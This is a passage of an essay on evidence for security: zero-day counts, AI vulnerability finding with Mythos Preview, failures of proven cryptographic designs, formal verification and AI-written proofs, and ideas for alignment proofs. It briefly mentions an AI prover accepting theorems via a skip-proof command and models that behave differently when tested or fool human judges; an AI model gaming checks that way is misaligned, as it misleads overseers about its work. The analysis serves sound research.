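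A low rate of break-ins therefore mostly reflects what attackers want and the resources an attack takes. It is weak evidence that the same defences would stop someone who wanted to get into one particular system and had the means to keep trying.

Zero-days that attackers have used are better evidence about determined opponents, since they work even on a system with every available patch. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. These counts include only what Google tracked and may change as older incidents come to light (Tarre, *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks*, 2026). Google could say who exploited 42 of the 90 zero-days in 2025. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that 18 of those 42 definitely or probably involved commercial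 surveillance vendors, companies whose business is breaking into other people's devices.

Charrier and colleagues see the count settling at between 60 and 100 a year, which shows that well-funded attackers still get into fully patched systems every year. The count doesn't show which side is ahead, because better defences would lower it, while richer attackers or better detection would raise it.

### Project Glasswing and AI that finds flaws

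All of those counts predate Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later weakened HAWK. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general release because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to a few major technology companies so that they could search their own software for vulnerabilities first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls this differential access, where defenders get a capability before attackers do. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

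Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on the AI model Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treated finding a flaw and writing an exploit as separate skills. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploit writing. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

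The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 major organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported was about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. This is only modest evidence, since recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one.

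Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos as good as elite human researchers but said it had not found any new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said Mythos and similar models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in) in under three weeks.

The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were less impressed with Mythos, which found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. But curl is one of the most thoroughly examined programs, and its developers had reportedly already run several AI tools on it. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The result could also mean that curl had few flaws left to find, which would be good news for defenders.

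Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in this kind of work may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws are serious. This matters because a person has to check each report. If the model can write a working exploit, that shows the flaw is real.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also found, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, that the model was clearly more capable than earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

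### Which side gains

Defenders have several advantages in a race to find flaws. They usually have the source code, they can search a program before releasing it, and one patch protects everyone who installs it. In the RAND study, outsiders found only one in 18 of the flaws in an attacker's stock each year, because few people were looking and there was a lot of code to search. Cheap AI searches could raise that rate. If defenders could find nine out of ten flaws in a program, most of the attacker's stock would disappear. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and if the program had 40, finding nine out of ten would still leave four.

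Attackers benefit from the delay between the release of a patch and its installation. They can compare the old code with the new to see what the patch fixed, but they still have to write an exploit for machines that run the old version. Mythos improved most clearly at writing exploits. Rescorla noted that many machines remain vulnerable months after a flaw becomes public, and some devices never receive patches.

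A simple model helps to compare these effects. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines install a patch every 30 days, and attackers have an exploit ready some time after the patch comes out:

| Time until the exploit is ready | Time for half the machines to install the patch | Machines still vulnerable when it is ready | Average exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 days (RAND's median) | 30 days | 60% | 26 days |
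| 1 day | 30 days | 98% | 42 days |
| 1 day | 15 days | 95% | 21 days |

Cutting the attacker's work from 22 days to one raises the average exposure by about 60%, but patching twice as fast more than cancels the increase. The number of patches could matter more. If software makers publish 3.6 times as many serious flaws, as they did in May, total exposure rises by the same factor unless users patch faster. Programs like Glasswing may therefore make unpatched machines less safe for a while, even as they make the latest versions safer.

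Google expects AI to speed up both attack and defence, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*. The data suggest that defenders have the advantage when they control their own code and can update it quickly, as the makers of browsers and supported phones can. Old flaws in OpenBSD and Firefox became rarer, memory-safety flaws in Android fell by more than 80% in five years, and Mythos found few flaws in curl. Attackers seem to have the advantage against equipment that owners update late or never, because each published patch reveals a flaw that they can still exploit there.

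The evidence from 2026 is mostly about how many flaws people found and how well models do on tests. The effect on break-ins is less clear. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like Mythos's become widely available, users will have to install patches much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

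## What a security proof rules out, and how proven designs failed

A security proof gives more assurance than a record of failed attacks because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of. Leading cryptography conferences have required proofs for new designs since the late 1990s. Yet researchers have broken several designs with published proofs, usually without contradicting what was proved.

### The one-time pad

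The one-time pad has the strongest guarantee in cryptography, which needs no assumption about what is hard to compute. The two parties share a random key with as many bits as the message. The sender flips the message bits where the key has a 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The receiver repeats the operation to get the message back.

Suppose the message is a single bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The key bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the encrypted bit is too, whatever the message was. An eavesdropper learns nothing from it, even with unlimited computing power. The same holds for longer messages, because every message of the right length has exactly one key that would have produced the intercepted text. Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949 and showed that this guarantee requires a key at least as long as the message.

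A one-time pad needs a key as long as the message. Encrypting a one-gigabyte video uses up a gigabyte of key, which the two parties must already have exchanged by some other secure route, whereas a 16-byte AES key can protect many such videos. The pad's key bits also can't be safely reused, because an eavesdropper can combine two messages encrypted with the same bits so that the key cancels out. American codebreakers read some Soviet telegrams in the 1940s because the makers of the pads had issued some pages twice.

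The proof covers only secrecy. Someone who intercepts a payment order can flip bits in the amount without being able to read it, and the bank would then pay the wrong sum even though the theorem is true.

### Security as a game

A cipher with a short key cannot meet Shannon's standard, because an attacker with enough time can try every key. Cryptographers therefore prove something weaker, that no attacker with a limited amount of computing power does noticeably better than guessing. They define this with a game between an attacker and a referee. The standard game for encryption has five steps:

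1. The referee picks a random key *k*.
2. The attacker asks for the encryptions of any messages it likes under *k*.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, *m*₀ and *m*₁.
4. The referee flips a coin to choose *b* = 0 or *b* = 1, and returns the encryption of *m_b*.
5. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, then guesses *b*.

An attacker that guesses at random wins half the time, so one that wins with probability 1/2 + ε has an advantage of ε. A design is secure in this sense if every attacker that runs for at most *t* steps and makes at most *q* requests has a negligible advantage.

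The game is deliberately easy to win, because the attacker doesn't have to find the key or read a message. A design that attackers still can't beat therefore leaks almost nothing. For example, an attacker that could learn only whether a message begins with "yes" would win every time by choosing one message that does and one that doesn't.

A cipher also fails the game if it always encrypts the same message to the same output, a weakness that is easy to overlook. The attacker can ask for the encryption of *m*₀ and compare it with the ciphertext they were given. Basic RSA has this weakness, which is one reason engineers add random padding to a message before encrypting it.

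A stricter version of the game also lets the attacker request decryptions of anything except the text returned in step 4. Real attackers have some of this power, because servers decrypt what strangers send them and often reveal something about the result. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher used such clues to break an early standard for RSA padding.

### From the game to a hard problem

The proof is usually a reduction, an argument that any attack on the design could be turned into a solution to a problem believed to be hard. For example, a simple cipher uses a program called a generator to stretch a short key into a long string of random-looking bits, then uses the string as a one-time pad. The proof assumes that no practical test can distinguish the generator's output from coin flips. To keep the argument short, we also assume that each key encrypts only one message, so the attacker makes no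 requests in steps 2 and 5.

Suppose a program A wins this game with advantage ε. Someone could then use A to build a program B that tests whether a string *r* came from the generator or from coin flips. B acts as the referee in A's game. It takes A's two messages, picks one at random, encrypts it with *r* as the pad and gives A the result. If A guesses correctly, B answers "generator". Otherwise, B answers "coin flips".

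If *r* came from coin flips, A is facing a true one-time pad and guesses correctly with probability exactly 1/2. If *r* came from the generator, A is playing the real game and guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + ε. The probability that B answers "generator" is therefore higher by ε when *r* came from the generator than when it came from coin flips. The proof assumes that no practical test can tell the two apart this way, so if the assumption holds, A cannot exist.

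The argument doesn't depend on how A works, so the proof can cover "every attack that the opponent can find". But it assumes that the generator is good, and nobody has proved that any generator is. Such a proof would settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem about the limits of computation.

*Provable Security in Cryptography* (Baignères, 2007) identifies Rabin's 1979 cryptosystem as the first design with a proof of this kind. Michael Rabin showed that reading its messages is as hard as factoring the key. By the same argument, anyone who can get the key's owner to decrypt chosen texts can use the answers to factor the key.

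### How much security the proof leaves

In the generator example, B does little more work than A and succeeds about as often, so the reduction is tight. Many reductions are looser. For instance, B may have to guess in advance which of A's many requests will matter, and the run fails if the guess is wrong.

Suppose the best known method for solving the hard problem takes 2^128 operations, and the reduction turns an attack that takes *C* operations into a solution that takes 2^30 × *C*. An attack that takes 2^90 operations would give a solution that takes 2^120, which contradicts the hardness assumption, so the proof rules out the attack. An attack that takes 2^100 operations would give a solution that takes 2^130, which is slower than the known method, so the proof does not rule it out. The proof therefore guarantees only 128 − 30 = 98 bits of security.

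This does not mean an attack taking 2^98 steps exists. Designers often treat the gap as an accident of the proof and leave the keys at their usual size, but then the proof no longer supports the advertised security level. For the proof to support 128 bits, they would need a problem with 158 bits of security. For RSA, the number field sieve formula suggests a key of about 4,900 bits instead of 3,072, which would make decryption take up to four times as long.

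*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) points out another gap, which is that the classic definitions consider only a single user. Real attackers can target everyone at once and may need only one victim. If an attack has chance ε of succeeding against each of *n* people, its chance of succeeding against at least one can be nearly *n*ε, as long as *n*ε is small. With a billion users, that is a loss of about 30 bits of security.

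### When the proof was wrong

In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way to pad messages before encrypting them with RSA. Their proof was supposed to show that OAEP was secure in the stricter game, where attackers can request decryptions, when used with any function that, like RSA, everyone can compute but only the key's owner can reverse. In 2001, Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* pointed out a gap in the proof and showed that no standard reduction could fill it.

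Users of OAEP had relied on an invalid proof for seven years, but they were lucky. Soon after the flaw was found, other cryptographers proved that OAEP with RSA was secure after all, using a mathematical property of RSA that other such functions may lack. The new reduction was not tight.

OCB2, which encrypts a message and adds a tag that reveals tampering, failed more seriously. It became an international standard in 2009, five years after publication. Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed that an attacker who had obtained a single suitable encryption could forge a message. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, trace the failure to a component that is secure only under certain restrictions, which OCB2 did not always follow. They also extended the attack to break the secrecy of messages. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", though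 he thought the successor, OCB3, seemed safe.

Koblitz and Menezes list ten other important proofs, including OAEP's, in which someone later found an error. Most had appeared at the field's two leading conferences. By the dates in their list, it took between two and eleven years to find the errors, with a median of about seven. Koblitz and Menezes blame tight conference deadlines, the practice of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers need not read, and the little credit researchers get for checking someone else's proof.

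An error in a proof does not always endanger the design. In 2012, researchers found an error in the proof for GCM and repaired it, though the repaired proof gives somewhat weaker guarantees. GCM now protects much of the web's traffic. But Koblitz and Menezes argue that until someone has worked out what an error means, it is safest to assume there is an attack.

Computers can check proofs more thoroughly than human reviewers do. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof of the central step in a method for protecting computation on encrypted data. It leaves open whether CKKS, a scheme that people would want to use with the method, meets the theorem's conditions. OCB2 failed because it did not meet the conditions of a component's proof, so machine-checking that proof would not have been enough to prevent the failure.

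### When the definition left something out

A design with a correct proof can still be broken if real attackers can do things that the game does not allow. This happened repeatedly to TLS, which secures web connections. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combined encryption with a check for tampering was secure, and wrote that current implementations were safe. His model left out the padding that fills the last block of a message.

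Two years later, researchers recovered parts of encrypted messages by sending altered copies to a server and working out, for instance from its response time, whether it had rejected them for bad padding or for tampering. TLS 1.1 removed most of the time difference in 2006, and its designers thought the rest was too small to exploit. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved this version secure, on the explicit condition that an attacker could not tell why a message was rejected. In 2013 Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan published an attack that used the remaining time difference to do so.

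None of these attacks contradicted a theorem. Attackers had to find weaknesses that the proofs didn't cover, but people's messages still leaked.

Theorists have tried to put timing and other physical clues into the game by assuming that no more than a certain amount leaks, say half the bits of the key. Koblitz and Menezes reply that no engineer can guarantee such a limit, since leakage depends on the chip, the software and how close the attacker can get. They consider a complete formal model hopeless and recommend dealing with each type of leak separately.

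Definitions can also become outdated. The standard definition of a secure signature, from 1984, requires that nobody can forge one. It does not require that a scheme stop people from claiming someone else's signature as their own, which no one had reason to do with signatures on paper. Suppose players in an online lottery sign their chosen numbers. After the draw, a cheat could create a new key that makes the winner's signature pass as the cheat's own, and collect the prize. Some signature schemes that meet the 1984 definition allow this. In 2015 researchers found the same weakness in a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, the most widely used certificate authority. It would have let an attacker obtain a valid certificate for any website, but the developers fixed it before deployment.

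Sometimes a proof covers a slightly different protocol from the one people use. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell proved the security of a method that two Bluetooth devices use to agree on a key. His proof assumed that the devices authenticate the public values they exchange in full. Each value has two coordinates, and the real protocol authenticated only one of them. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann exploited this difference in an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations and had a 25% chance of giving both devices a key the attacker knew.

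### When the assumption was false

A reduction shows that a design is secure only if the problem it relies on is hard. SIKE also had a proof, but attacks in 2022 solved the problem that the proof assumed to be hard.

Many proofs rely on problems that somebody invented for one design, unlike factoring, which has interested mathematicians for centuries. In 2013, for instance, cryptographers introduced approximate multilinear maps, which seemed to make several long-sought kinds of protocol possible. Researchers proposed four versions of the underlying assumption, and others showed that all four were false. *A Practical Neighborhood Search Attack on Oracle MLWE* (Wang, Esgin and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical attack on a variant of a standard lattice problem, at sizes that were supposed to give 128 bits of security.

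ROS, a problem behind one of Claus Schnorr's signature schemes, resisted attack even longer than SIKE did. Schnorr pointed out in 2001 that the scheme would be unsafe if ROS were easy to solve. In 2021 researchers found an efficient way to solve it, which showed that the scheme was insecure when a signer handled several requests at once.

Koblitz and Menezes explain that obscure assumptions attract little scrutiny because cryptanalysts can do a lot of work on them for a small result. Solving the assumed problem may invalidate the proof without breaking the design, and the designers can then publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem. Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai, both theorists who rely on proofs in their own work, worry that the trend toward such assumptions could end with designers assuming that their scheme is secure.

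### AI tools and published proofs

Checking the layers between a design and its assumption has recently become much easier. *AI grinding* describes how Lukasz Olejnik, who has a doctorate in computer science but not in cryptography, has AI models propose many possible flaws and then tries to eliminate the false ones. In August 2026 he examined a newly published scheme for computing on encrypted data and found a failure the same day.

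Its designers claimed that breaking the Pradhan CRT-RLWE scheme was at least as hard as solving Ring-LWE, a standard lattice problem in which random noise hides a secret. *Key Recovery from Residue-Confined Errors in the Pradhan CRT-RLWE Construction* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) shows that their reduction changes the noise, so it does not prove this claim. Some kinds of noise that the designers' conditions allow disappear completely, and anyone can then usually compute the secret key from the public one. The attack does not make Ring-LWE itself easier to solve.

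Two other failures also left the basic lattice problem intact. One voting protocol is meant to protect people from coercion by letting them produce fake receipts, but the fakes differ statistically from real ones at every permitted setting. The other failure was in a commitment scheme, which should hold someone to a value they choose now and reveal later. Its checking rule didn't exclude a trivial case, so a cheater could reveal any value.

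*CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 tasks for testing how well AI models attack real designs, produced a similar result. Anthropic's Mythos 5 recovered the key of KINDI, an entry in NIST's post-quantum contest, and its attack exposed a previously unreported mistake in KINDI's published security proof. Because all these cases come from searches for failures, we can't use them to estimate what share of published proofs are wrong. But they suggest that an error that once went unnoticed for seven years might now be found in days if someone looks for it.

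### Are proven designs safer?

In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), Koblitz and Menezes argued that applying the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics to cryptography often leads to confusing and misleading papers. Koblitz co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, so the criticism came from inside the field. They preferred the word "argument" to "proof" because calling something a proof may discourage people from questioning it as they would an argument.

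They want to keep proofs, and agree with the theorist Jonathan Katz that rejecting them for falling short of pure mathematics would be "snobbery at its purest". In their view, proofs make designers state things precisely, and difficulty in completing one can reveal a weak point. Proofs also rule out some types of attack, so both testers and attackers can concentrate on the rest.

Katz, Yehuda Lindell and Oded Goldreich make the larger claim that rigorous proofs have turned cryptography from an art into a science. Bernstein quotes another defender of proofs, who says design errors usually show up as attacks that get around the hard problem instead of solving it, which a reduction is meant to prevent. The standard example is Bleichenbacher's attack, which broke a padding method that had no proof. A reduction from RSA would have ruled out the attack.

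The sides also disagree about whether pursuing better proofs leads to better designs. Many proofs treat a hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary box that returns a random output for each new input. Some theorists object that no real function behaves like this, and have constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. Koblitz and Menezes answer that those schemes are contrived, and that two decades of use have produced no realistic failure. Hundreds of papers have offered designs whose proofs avoid random oracles. Some of these designs are weaker products despite their better proofs, because they are more complicated than the originals and more exposed to physical attacks.

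Lists of failures cannot show whether proven designs fail less often than others. Ten flawed proofs would be a bad record out of a hundred but an excellent one out of ten thousand. Bernstein points out that Koblitz and Menezes survey many failures of proven designs without counting the failures of other designs, or how many designs of each kind there are. The defender's "usually" also rests on anecdotes, and nobody has compared the two failure rates.

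It would be difficult to compare the failure rates of designs with and without proofs fairly. Someone would have to decide which proofs count, because it is trivial to prove that a design is as secure as itself. And since reviewers at good conferences expect a proof, designs without one come more often from outsiders, as the home-made function in the Open Smart Grid Protocol did. Those designs would probably fail more often even if proofs were useless. Contest entries might make a better sample, and Bernstein suggests measuring how well a rule favouring the designs with the most theorems would have performed.

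Until someone does this, the case for proofs rests mostly on how they work. A correct reduction from a well-studied problem rules out a large class of attacks. That should help unless the proof makes the design more complicated or people less careful, but how much it helps is unknown.

### What a definition of success would be for alignment

Cryptographers could start proving things about encryption because they had found a definition of success that fits in five short steps. Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published the idea behind it in 1982, after people had used ciphers for thousands of years. The referee decides who won by comparing the attacker's guess with the coin, which requires no judgement.

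Villa and Durak (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, propose applying cryptography's formal approach to AI. A simple alignment game might start with a trained model and an examiner, who wins by finding a situation in which the model acts against its developers' intentions. Most of the game carries over easily from cryptography, but the referee has to decide whether an action went against those intentions, and nobody has a short formal test for that. A panel of people could decide each case. A proof would then cover only whether the panel approves of the model's actions, and a capable model might find harmful actions that the panel would approve.

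Narrower properties are easier to define. A referee can check whether a program ever sends data to an address not on a list, and machine-checked software already meets similar specifications. One could also adapt the coin flip by asking an analyst to distinguish records of a model's behaviour in tests from records of its behaviour in comparable real use. If no analyst could do better than chance, the model would be behaving the same way in both settings, but it could still be behaving badly in both.

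Even with a good definition, no one knows of a hard problem that an AI model would have to solve in order to misbehave. By contrast, breaking a cipher with a sound reduction from factoring would mean factoring large numbers, which many capable people have tried and failed to do efficiently. Without such a problem to rely on, an alignment proof would have to be unconditional, like the one for the one-time pad, or depend on a new assumption about how trained models behave. In cryptography, new assumptions have often turned out to be false once enough people examined them.

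## What verified software has delivered, and plans to extend it to AI

Most security proofs concern a design on paper. A mistake in the program that implements it can still undo the security of a sound design, as the Heartbleed bug did. Formal verification extends the proof to the program itself.

### What the computer checks and what people must trust

Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise logical statement of what a program must do. A person or an AI model writes a proof that the program meets the specification. A separate program, the proof checker, checks that every step follows from a small set of logical rules, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

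A simple program might remove the sign from a whole number, so that 5 and −5 both give 5. Its specification might require that for every input *x*, the result is either *x* or −*x* and is never negative. The obvious program returns *x* if *x* is at least zero and −*x* otherwise. However, a computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits can hold −2,147,483,648 but not 2,147,483,648, so the program usually returns that negative number unchanged. A random test would use this input about once in 4.3 billion tries, but anyone trying to prove the program correct would be unable to complete the proof because of it.

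If the specification had required only that the result never be negative, a program that always returns 0 would have passed. The checker tests whether the program meets the specification, but only a person can judge whether the specification matches what the users wanted.

A proof's trusted computing base is everything the proof assumes is correct. It usually includes the specification, proof checker, compiler, operating system and processor, and any unproved code that connects the verified program to the outside world.

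### A kernel, a compiler and a helicopter

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, so a flaw in it can defeat every other protection. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C meet its specification. They first showed that a detailed design matched an abstract specification, then that the C code matched the design. Most of the work in the first stage went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every request to the kernel. One example is that no two objects overlap in memory.

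The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the team expected the proof for a second kernel to take only six. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that each line of C required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work.

Students and other developers who used the kernel had found 16 defects in its C code before verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

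Changing verified software also takes a lot of work. Adding one feature altered less than 5% of the code, but verifying the code again took about a person-year because the feature broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on. New hardware also needs new proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4, reports that it finished the security proofs for 64-bit ARM processors in August 2026, two years after proving that the kernel behaves correctly on them.

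CompCert is a verified compiler for C whose proofs take up eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Tests of CompCert come close to a controlled experiment on whether verification prevents errors. Around 2010, researchers at the University of Utah ran randomly generated C programs through many compilers and checked for wrong results. Every compiler they tried had errors, including early versions of CompCert, whose errors were in parts without a proof. But after about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong output from the newest version of CompCert, a result that seL4's website quotes. No other compiler in the test did as well. Nobody has a comparison this clear for security proofs, and random programs are a much weaker test than an opponent.

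The US defence research agency DARPA hired a red team, professionals who attack a system to test it, for its programme High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The programme rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and then of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start, the red team could have taken over the helicopter almost as easily as a home Wi-Fi network, according to a press article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. Engineers then put seL4 underneath the other software to keep the components apart. The red team got six weeks and more access than a real attacker could expect, but failed to disrupt the helicopter's operation.

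In a later test, the attackers struck in mid-flight through rogue camera software and an infected USB stick. *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019) reports that they compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft. This is what one would expect from the proofs, which covered the isolation between components but not flaws in the camera software. Six weeks of failure by one team would be weak evidence on its own, given how long SIKE lasted before it was broken, but here it agrees with a proof that rules out whole classes of attack.

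### Where verified systems failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search of more than eight months that found 16 bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The other two were in specifications or checks on them.

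Several of the shim-layer bugs came from mistaken assumptions about networks. Verdi's server crashed when a user's request arrived in parts, because the system relied on each request arriving in one piece. Chapar depended on the network never losing or repeating a message, but it sent messages by a method that allows both. The specification of the third system, IronFleet, failed to require that a repeated request be carried out only once.

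None of the 16 bugs was in the proved protocols. Protocols are hard to get right, and the same researchers found many protocol bugs in mature unverified systems. The faulty parts were usually a few hundred lines long, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. The researchers examined only three verified systems, all of them research prototypes.

A well-known failure in Wi-Fi involved a proof about a protocol rather than a program. In 2005 researchers proved that the opening exchange of WPA2, which protected most wireless networks, keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that tricks a device into installing the same key twice. This resets a counter that should never repeat, so the device encrypts different messages with the same stream of key bits, the mistake that exposed the Soviet telegrams. The key itself stayed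 secret, as the researchers had proved, but their proof did not cover when a device installs the key.

The Spectre flaws, made public in January 2018, were in the processors themselves. To save time, a modern processor predicts which way a program will go and works ahead. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the processor's fast memory that another program can detect by timing its own reads. A program can therefore correctly refuse a forbidden request and still leak the data, because the processor fetched it before the check finished. Program proofs of the time assumed a simpler processor that leaves no such traces, so they all remained valid even though the software they covered could leak data.

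Verified cryptographic software has had similar trouble. HACL\*, a library used in Firefox and Linux, contains about 135,000 lines of C and assembly that tools generated from verified code, plus 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code, just over 1% of the total. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), by one of the library's creators, reports that in nine years the developers twice found errors in the specifications, and that users more often found errors in the connecting code.

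Bhargavan was responding to criticism of a newer library, libcrux, and added that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. The critics then looked for one, and Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reported three. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, the new encryption standard, and one was in a proof described as complete in the documentation. By June, Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) had listed 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unproved code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and four were in specifications and proofs.

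If a specification is wrong, the proof no longer shows that the program's answers are right. The answers may still be right, and libcrux's developers also test the program against standard examples. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects' developers differ in how clearly they tell users what the proofs cover.

Even when a program is verified, the software that runs it can have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post by kirancodes, describes feeding unusual inputs to a verified data-compression program written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The test exposed a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the unverified code that every Lean program needs to run.

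### What the specification leaves out

Like the attacks on TLS, these failures mostly came from details nobody had thought to write down, such as repeated messages, the moment a key is installed, or the processor's speculative execution. Klein and colleagues anticipated that a cynic might say a verified program merely has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They answered that seL4's specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to notice its mistakes.

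In the earlier example with 100 places for a flaw, a proof that covers 95 of them cuts the opponent's chance of success from 63% to about 5%. But the remaining five are probably the hardest to specify. If each has a 5% chance of being flawed instead of 1%, the opponent succeeds 23% of the time, which is much better than 63% but far from a guarantee of security.

Testers and attackers can also use a list of assumptions to decide where to look for bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that concentrates on the specifications, the verification tools and the connecting code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

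### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, verification was too expensive for most software. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would change this, and within a year AI models were writing proofs on a scale no team of people could match.

The best-measured example is *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once in shared memory. A single lemma, or intermediate theorem, in Iris can take an expert hours or days to prove. The model received one lemma at a time and wrote a proof. If the checker rejected the proof, the model was given the error and tried again, up to 30 times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules without expert help. Earlier AI systems had proved between about 12% and 48% of the theorems in their own, mostly easier,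 tests.

The result overstates how much of a verification project the model could do alone. People had already chosen and stated the lemmas, which is a large part of the work. The proofs had also been public for years, so the model may have seen many of them in training. It did equally well on 72 lemmas that nobody had yet translated into Lean, but those also had published proofs in the original language.

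In *lf-lean*, from the company Theorem Labs, AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean and proved the translations faithful. The models handled 97% of the statements unaided. People spent about two days on six of the hardest, and the models then finished the rest. The company estimates that people alone would have needed almost three years of work.

The savings in money may be smaller. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) counts between 70,000 and 140,000 separate goals in seL4's proofs. Another AI system averaged $12.60 per problem, and at that rate proving them all would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. seL4's own proofs took 11 person-years, or $2.2 million at an assumed $200,000 per person-year. On those figures, AI would save between a fifth and three-fifths of the cost. It would also finish much sooner, and the price of AI at a given level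 of ability has been falling.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The libraries' developers already tested them with large numbers of random inputs. Claude turned those tests into specifications and proved that the compiled programs would exit normally for every input under 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that the work exposed hundreds of bugs the random tests had missed.

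This is a much weaker property than the one Klein and colleagues proved for seL4, since a program that does nothing also exits normally. It holds for 239 particular entry points on a modelled processor and operating system (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). But nobody had to write a new specification by hand, which made it possible to cover so many libraries at once.

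Google DeepMind tried to prove stronger properties of a single program. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved in *AlphaProof Code* (2026) that compiled code from Signal's library protects messages as the protocol is meant to. For example, someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The proofs apply to the machine code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct, whereas the 2009 proof of seL4 did. They cover one-to-one conversations in a small test program and leave out much of the library (EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026)).

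The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but nobody needs to read them because the checker verifies them. They rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people must get right. That is only 0.4% of the total, but it is three times as long as the entire seL4 kernel. As proofs take less effort to produce, deciding what to prove accounts for more of the remaining work and risk.

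An AI prover also needs checks that a human one seldom does. Proof languages have a command that marks a theorem as finished without proving it, and an agent that has to get a proof accepted may use that command. Kan and colleagues banned it and checked that the model had not dropped or altered any lemmas.

### Guarantees for AI itself

None of this shows that an AI model is safe. One could verify the fairly short program that runs a model, but the model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody wrote to a specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, instead proposes proving claims about the effects of an AI system's actions. The approach needs a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the outcomes to avoid. A verifier must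 then show that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

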